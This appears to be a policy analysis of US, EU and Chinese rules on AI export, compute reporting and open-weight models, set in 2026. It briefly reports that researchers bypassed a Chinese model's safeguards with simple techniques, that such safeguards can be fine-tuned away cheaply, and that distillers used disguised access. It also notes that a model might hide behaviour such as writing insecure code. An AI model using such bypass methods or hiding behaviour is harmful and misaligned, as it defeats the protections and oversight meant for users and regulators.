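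The regulations generally exempt published software. Even if Commerce were right that giving people access to a model releases it, Anthropic could argue that it had therefore already released Fable to the world by putting it on public sale on 9 June. The argument would not work for Mythos, which only a few partners could use.

Other laws might have been safer for some purposes. The Treasury already restricts certain cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, although the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. BIS could also have published a temporary control on models with specified abilities, so that other developers would at least have known whether it covered their models.

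### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, so one of its customers brought the first court challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that the model and its answers were informational materials that the government could not block.

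The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, which would have been an obstacle for Legion. Courts can still generally consider a claim that an agency has exceeded its legal powers, and that claim was the strongest part of Legion's case.

The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge has decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that without clear rules "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

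The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right, in the letter of 26 June, to adjust the licence requirements again. When a House member asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". The threat of such requirements can influence companies for a long time without a court ruling on it, particularly if the government withdraws each order before a judge can decide.

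### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The June order was about people using a finished model. A foreign company, like the hypothetical French company in Indiana, can also rent American chips to train its own model. BIS's 2024 reporting rule would not have covered many such companies.

Commerce tried to close this gap with a separate proposal in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those buying through foreign resellers, and to record details such as their physical addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The idea came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers to hide their location.

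Biden's 2023 executive order called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A company would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department after learning of the training. The order provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 operations on a large computing cluster, in line with the main reporting requirement.

Officials would therefore have learned the French company's name and that it was training a very large model in Indiana, but not its test results or security plans, which the cloud company wouldn't normally have. The proposal also wouldn't have helped officials check an American developer's compute figures, since it covered only foreign customers. US cloud companies could also have lost foreign customers who disliked the checks to competitors from other countries.

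Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on training runs, though Trump's 2021 order still supported the identity checks.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued a much more ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for a short list of allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. It would also have required licences for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

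Fernhill would probably have had to apply for a licence to put a copy of its model in a Malaysian data centre, and officials would have learned from the application where the copy was going and who would hold it. It could have kept the weights in Virginia and sold Malaysians access over the internet without a licence. The rule protected the weights from theft and transfer but did not restrict what foreigners could ask the model.

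The part on chips would have shown officials where large clusters abroad were. JD Supra describes one provision requiring certain buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not pass on the chips outside those countries, even by renting them out as a cloud service. For the largest shipments, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left.

The rule measured shipments in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In an 8-bit format the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same, which avoids the ambiguity in Biden's threshold for clusters. The largest shipments were those above 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

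BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May as the compliance date for most of its requirements. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later, the department was therefore not enforcing its only control designed for model weights, and was improvising a broader one. BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

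### Renting American chips abroad

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to an office in another country. BIS confirmed this in guidance issued in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia, because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

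A new rule has restricted remote access to supercomputing capabilities since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has narrowed but not abandoned its old position on cloud computing.

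The rule controls the chip rather than the remote connection to it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip abroad needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

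That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. BIS has set the limit for Chinese customers far below the level at which Biden wanted American developers to report. This makes sense for a rule meant to deny a rival computing power for many kinds of useful work, not just to find the largest models.

Suppose a Norwegian data centre bought 20,000 H100s for European customers and now wants to rent 5,000 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The rule applies despite the subsidiary's Irish address because its parent is Chinese. It also covers a change of use after the original sale, so the data centre needs a licence even though it already owns the chips. It can't avoid this requirement by dividing the work between two of its sites if they are linked and share resources.

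The Norwegian company might have no office or money in the United States, so American officials could not easily fine it, but they could stop it from buying more chips. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

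BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report those sales. Officials will therefore get some information about American companies' clusters in these countries even when the chips need no licence.

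The rule seems to leave a gap within the United States. A chip sale between two American companies there is not an export, so the Shenzhen company might still be able to rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, officials would have learned who that customer was.

| | What officials would learn | What they would still not know | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, 2024 | Who the foreign customer is, and that it is training a very large model | What the model can do | Never in force |
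| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Where copies of weights and large shipments of chips are going | Who uses a model over the internet | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly removed in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Which companies from embargoed countries want to rent many chips abroad | What they train, unless BIS asks | In force |

None of these measures would produce regular reports on how people abroad use American models. Officials would have to get that information from the developer, which keeps records of its customers and their requests.

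### Allies and other foreign users

Commerce could enforce the June order with a letter to one company in San Francisco, without finding any foreign users. But Lutnick could not choose whom the order affected in practice, and The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) complained that a researcher in London and a company in Berlin got the same treatment as users in hostile countries. Losing access to the model also weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the danger was that hackers would find flaws faster, it made little sense to take the same tool away from friendly defenders.

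American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government whether its international partners could have access. A security team at a German power company had to wait for American officials to decide on its access.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But a company in Berlin deciding whether to build its product on Claude would suffer the same interruption whatever the reason, and its own government could do little to shorten it.

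The November rule can be more selective because few customers rent thousands of chips from a data centre, which can investigate who owns each of those customers. Anthropic offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports would be expensive and intrusive, and a determined spy could use someone else's identity. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that controls on use turn private companies into gatekeepers whose commercial interests don't always match the public's.

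Better identity checks might also make foreign users' access less secure. In June, Americans had their own reasons to want the order lifted. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter, members of Congress demanded explanations, and an American company went to court. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, most of its American customers would not have noticed, and the government would have faced much less pressure to restore access to the models.

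## Developers and models beyond US reach, and what other governments require

When a Chinese company trains its own model in China, the US government can't demand a report, and it can seldom stop the training except by keeping the company from getting chips. US officials have to learn about the model in other ways, and how much they learn depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights.

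### Training outside the United States

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an unusually full account of how DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1. It lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so by the usual formula the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order, so V3 would not have triggered a report under the order even if DeepSeek had been a US company.

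DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Outsiders can check this number against the compute figure, and the two are consistent if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is plausible. But DeepSeek says its figures exclude the research and experiments that came before V3's official training, and outsiders can't tell how much computing those took.

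If a foreign developer trains on American chips, US officials may have export licences, sales records or cloud bills to work from. If it trains on Huawei's chips, they have to rely on intelligence, satellite images and estimates of Huawei's output, as Cottier and Bye did for Horinger. Officials can learn from these sources that a company has enough chips for a large run, but not what it is training or what the model will be able to do.

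Officials can learn much more once the weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that they had set it up properly.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a test of building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it earned 21.4% of the available marks, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming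 test that Z.ai could not have trained for.

Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking or on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The US government has better evidence about GLM-5.2 than it would have had under BIS's 2024 rule about an American model whose developer had run no tests.

But CAISI's evidence came three weeks after the release, and anyone planning an attack had access to the same model throughout that time. The tests also don't show what Z.ai will train next, how it guards its unreleased models, or what its own staff use. To work out the training compute, officials can count the parameters in a published model, but they need the developer to tell them how many tokens it was trained on.

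A developer that keeps its weights private is harder to examine. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but didn't publish the weights until November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Until then, an outside tester would have had to query the model on a computer someone else controlled. If that computer was Moonshot's, the company could have seen which attacks the tester was interested in.

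### Models that anyone can download

UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 because it might help foreign military intelligence. Five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model with comparable hacking skills, and a letter to Moonshot could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded.

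On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on such models. The Republican chairmen of both committees wrote that nobody should still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They relied partly on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

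The chairmen overstate the change. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thinks the gap has broadly held since. The capabilities of downloadable models are more worrying than the gap, because a model half a year behind today's best can already do serious damage.

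Safeguards do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights can be downloaded. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, and closed models like Claude can have filters that a downloaded model lacks. But even good safeguards on GLM-5.3 would not have lasted, because anyone with the weights can remove them through further training. The chairmen estimate that the necessary computing would cost a few thousand dollars.

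The committees also looked at American companies that use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used them for customer help, programming and inventory. An Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 conversations a day on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

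This makes use of the models very hard to trace. A company that downloads Qwen may leave only an entry in a website's log, and it can then modify the model, rename it and sell it inside another product. Importing Huawei equipment, by contrast, creates invoices and customs forms, and inspectors can find the equipment itself. The committees got their information by asking three companies for documents and briefings. Congress or a regulator could ask many more American companies, but nobody could compile a full list of users in other countries.

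The chairmen compare these models to the Huawei equipment that rural phone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison fits the cost of switching better than the risk of spying, because a model on Airbnb's American servers doesn't have to send anything to China. But a model could still have hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss it.

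The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the government test them systematically. One of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of components that would let a buyer see which model is inside a product. This would help a hospital that wants to know what it has bought, but it would not affect criminals, because they won't fill one in. The chairmen cite press reports that a hacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn used a Chinese attack tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

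US reporting law also has a gap for American companies that build on these models. Suppose an American company takes a Chinese model and spends 10^25 operations improving it. The Chinese developer is beyond the reach of US law, and the American company is well under the 10^26 threshold. Under SB 53, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own compute passes that threshold. Neither company would have to report the improved model, even if it were the best hacking tool in the country.

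### Distillation

A Chinese developer can also benefit from an American training run without obtaining the weights, by training on the model's answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies they accuse of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens collected through millions of requests since late 2024.

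American labs generally don't sell to users in China, so the companies bought access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which disguise where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a lab blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies designed some requests to get the model to write out its reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer. The agencies advise labs to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to share information with one another, and to slightly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers so that the copied models turn out worse.

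China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and promised countermeasures if the US punished Chinese firms.

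The ministry is right about distillation, which the agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. But the agencies object mainly to the disguised access and the broken terms of use, which the ministry doesn't address in its statement. An American company that distils an open-weight Chinese model usually has the developer's permission, so the two cases aren't equivalent. Still, breaking a company's terms is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, so "malicious" is a strong word for some of this conduct.

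Sources disagree on how far distillation explains China's progress. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws partly on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

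The number of tokens a company collects from another model's answers is a poor measure of how much those answers help it. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3, but a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can matter far more than its size suggests, as OpenAI's o1 showed for reinforcement learning. Distilled answers can save a company the work of finding out which examples teach a model to reason, and no compute total includes that work.

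Some of the agencies' evidence is inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the two American models would still be too recent for the period they give.

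They also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available only from 9 to 12 June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference by 17 July, according to Shen. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than three weeks to collect the data, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the end of Kimi K3's training. Those answers evidently didn't transfer Anthropic's lead in hacking, since Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as leading American models in July. Fable's safeguards would have made its answers on hacking poor training data anyway.

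Distillation probably shortens the gap by some months and saves the six companies a lot of money, but they would probably still be serious developers without it. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published methods of their own that American labs study.

US authorities can learn about distillation more easily than about a training run in Hangzhou, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the requests, payment records and network addresses on American servers. BIS could have asked for these records under the catch-all topic in its 2024 proposal. Officials can't see what happens to the answers to those requests afterwards, or how much of a finished model's skill comes from them.

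### The EU's duties for American companies

American companies already report to a foreign government under the EU's AI Act, which applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from that and some other duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

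The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of knowing that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission keeps a public list of these models.

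Fernhill, the imaginary Delaware company, decided in March 2026 to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it had to notify the European Commission within about two weeks, because it already knew the run would pass 10^25 operations. Unless there is an incident, its first document under SB 53 isn't due until it releases the model in January 2027. The Commission would therefore learn of the run about nine months before Fernhill had to tell any American official.

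Many developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a set of detailed commitments they can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. California's SB 53 doesn't cover a theft that hurts nobody, so an American lab whose weights were stolen by spies might have to report it to the EU but not to California.

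The EU also asks about more kinds of harm. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that every current US state bill concentrates on catastrophes with high thresholds for deaths or damage, while the EU also covers dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU's broader scope produces more information, but reports on manipulation do little to help assess risks such as nerve agents.

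The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for four months, and a company under investigation has a right to reply, so a large fine before 2027 would be surprising. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025 but still has to obey the Act, and its compliance would be worth watching.

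The Act covers Chinese developers on the same terms, which makes it broader than anything in force in the United States. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so 3% would be about $3 million and the fine would instead be capped at €15 million, roughly a sixth of its revenue. Collecting a fine from a company with few European assets would be difficult. The power to withdraw a model from the market is also nearly useless once thousands of Europeans have downloaded it. And a model trained with as little compute as V3 would fall below the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

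### May Brussels and Washington share what they receive?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires European officials to keep companies' confidential information secret, but it allows them to exchange it with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with adequate protection. The US would need an agency that could sign such an arrangement and keep to it. The NSA would be interested in a memo on the weaknesses of Mistral's next model, for example, so the Commission would probably want a firm promise about who could see it.

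The US government has little to offer in return, because it receives no regular reports. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to federal agencies but doesn't mention foreign governments. Information that companies give CAISI under voluntary agreements is subject to the terms of those agreements and to a general federal law against disclosing trade secrets.

A company can avoid most of these restrictions on sharing by letting officials share its documents or by sending the same file to both governments. CAISI and UK AISI have jointly tested American models before release with the developers' consent. Officials can also exchange testing methods freely, since these don't usually contain trade secrets.

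### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese regulators focus on a model's public release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before it offers a chatbot that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can also require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

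A 2024 technical standard sets out what companies should test. Each company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. It must also answer nearly all of another set, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

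This gives Chinese officials more detail about training data than BIS asked for, but most of it concerns what the chatbot will say to the public. The measures don't apply to a model that isn't offered to people in mainland China, so a company could carry out a training run of any size for its own staff without filing anything under them. Belfield noted in 2024 that a draft of a Chinese AI law contained a compute threshold, but China has not enacted one. Under this system, Chinese officials would learn quite late about a model that was good at designing pathogens, and the US government would not be informed at all.

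On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft therefore treats sending a model abroad as an export and answering a foreigner's prompt as a service, which matches the position Lutnick's critics took in their June dispute with him.

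Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simpler licensing. A company would need permission to put a restricted closed model in a data centre in Frankfurt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese officials will therefore learn where some models are going, much as American officials would have under the AI Diffusion Rule.

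The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could both help and hurt the United States. Attackers outside China would lose a source of cheap and capable tools, but American companies would have to find other suppliers. CAISI would also lose the weights it now downloads for its tests, so Washington would know less about the models even though they would still exist.

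### Joining national systems together

No government gets reports on every developer, so several people have proposed ways to connect the national reporting systems. The proposals differ mainly in how many governments have to agree.

| | Who would have to agree | What officials could check | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Two governments, such as the US and the EU | Whether the other's regulator is competent | Similar duties in the EU and three US states |
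| Certification of whole countries | Enough countries with large markets or chip factories | Whether a country has suitable laws and enforces them | Comparable systems for aviation and money laundering |
| International inspection | The US, China and the main chip-producing countries | Where the chips are and, in part, what they are doing | National testing institutes that work together, but no inspectors |

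Under mutual recognition, each government accepts a report that a company has made to the other. US and EU regulators already do this for medicines by relying on each other's factory inspections. CSIS found that all nine AI frameworks it studied call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them, so one set of documents could satisfy several regulators with little rewriting.

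Companies would save a little, because reporting is cheap. The bigger difficulty is that the US government has no reporting requirement for the EU to recognise. California has one, but a state can't easily negotiate with the EU. The Trump administration also dislikes European technology rules, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, an agreement would become fairly easy. But the agreement would cover companies that already report to somebody, and it would provide no new information about DeepSeek unless DeepSeek complied with the EU's rules.

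*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries rather than companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal excludes military AI, presumably because no large power would accept outside checks on it.

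Governments already do something similar in aviation and finance. The US aviation regulator assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new flights to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers there with more suspicion. The best argument for this proposal is that neither system requires every country to sign up first, because a few countries with large markets can put enough pressure on the rest.

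Import restrictions based on certification have two serious problems. The first is that customs officers can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a washing machine, though they can identify the airline that owns a plane. Before long, nearly every product will have been made with some help from AI. A ban limited to models and AI services would be easier to apply, but Airbnb's use of Qwen shows how a model can enter a country without anybody selling it. The second problem is that the United States might fail certification, since it has only three state laws, a voluntary federal review and no federal regulator with a duty to collect reports. The US government is unlikely to join an organisation that could declare the country uncertified and invite others to restrict imports from its AI companies.

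Belfield goes further and proposes an International AI Agency that would promote the sharing of AI's benefits and check that countries comply with safety rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. The agency would grow out of the network of national testing institutes, which included those of Britain, the United States and Japan but not China. It would begin with joint tests and move on to trial inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number, record its owners in a registry and allow random audits. Countries without certified rules could not import the chips.

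Inspectors could soon check some of this by counting the chips in a building, comparing their serial numbers with a registry and reading the electricity meter. A month-long run of 10^26 operations needs about 100,000 H100s, which draw well over 100 megawatts, too much to hide from a power company. Smaller runs are easier to hide. Ansari cites a figure of 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes use.

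Proving what a chip computed is much harder. Ansari rated 20 kinds of technical check and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as secure counters on chips and mathematical proof of how a company trained its model, are the least developed. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, since hardware that nobody can tamper with is unrealistic. The IAEA uses seals on the same principle. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate, although it doesn't prevent theft.

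An AI agency would need the power to look for undeclared sites from the start, which the nuclear inspectors had to seek later. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the sites it declared, but its secret weapons programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agency could look for unregistered data centres by using infrared images to detect their heat, a method Ansari also describes. But it would still be inspecting machines, and the danger lies in the model, a file that fits on a few hard drives. A country could train a model before the first inspection, or steal one, and inspectors would have nothing to find except the chips needed to run it.

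Countries would accept all this only if they badly wanted the chips. Access to chips was a stronger incentive in 2024 than it is now, although Huawei still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. China and the United States would both have to let foreigners into the buildings that matter most to them economically and perhaps militarily.

According to Xinhua, the two presidents have agreed to something much smaller, an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It might reasonably start with warnings about incidents, such as a stolen model or an attack by an AI agent that nobody controls. Both sides would have a reason to share such warnings, and neither would have to open a data centre to inspectors.
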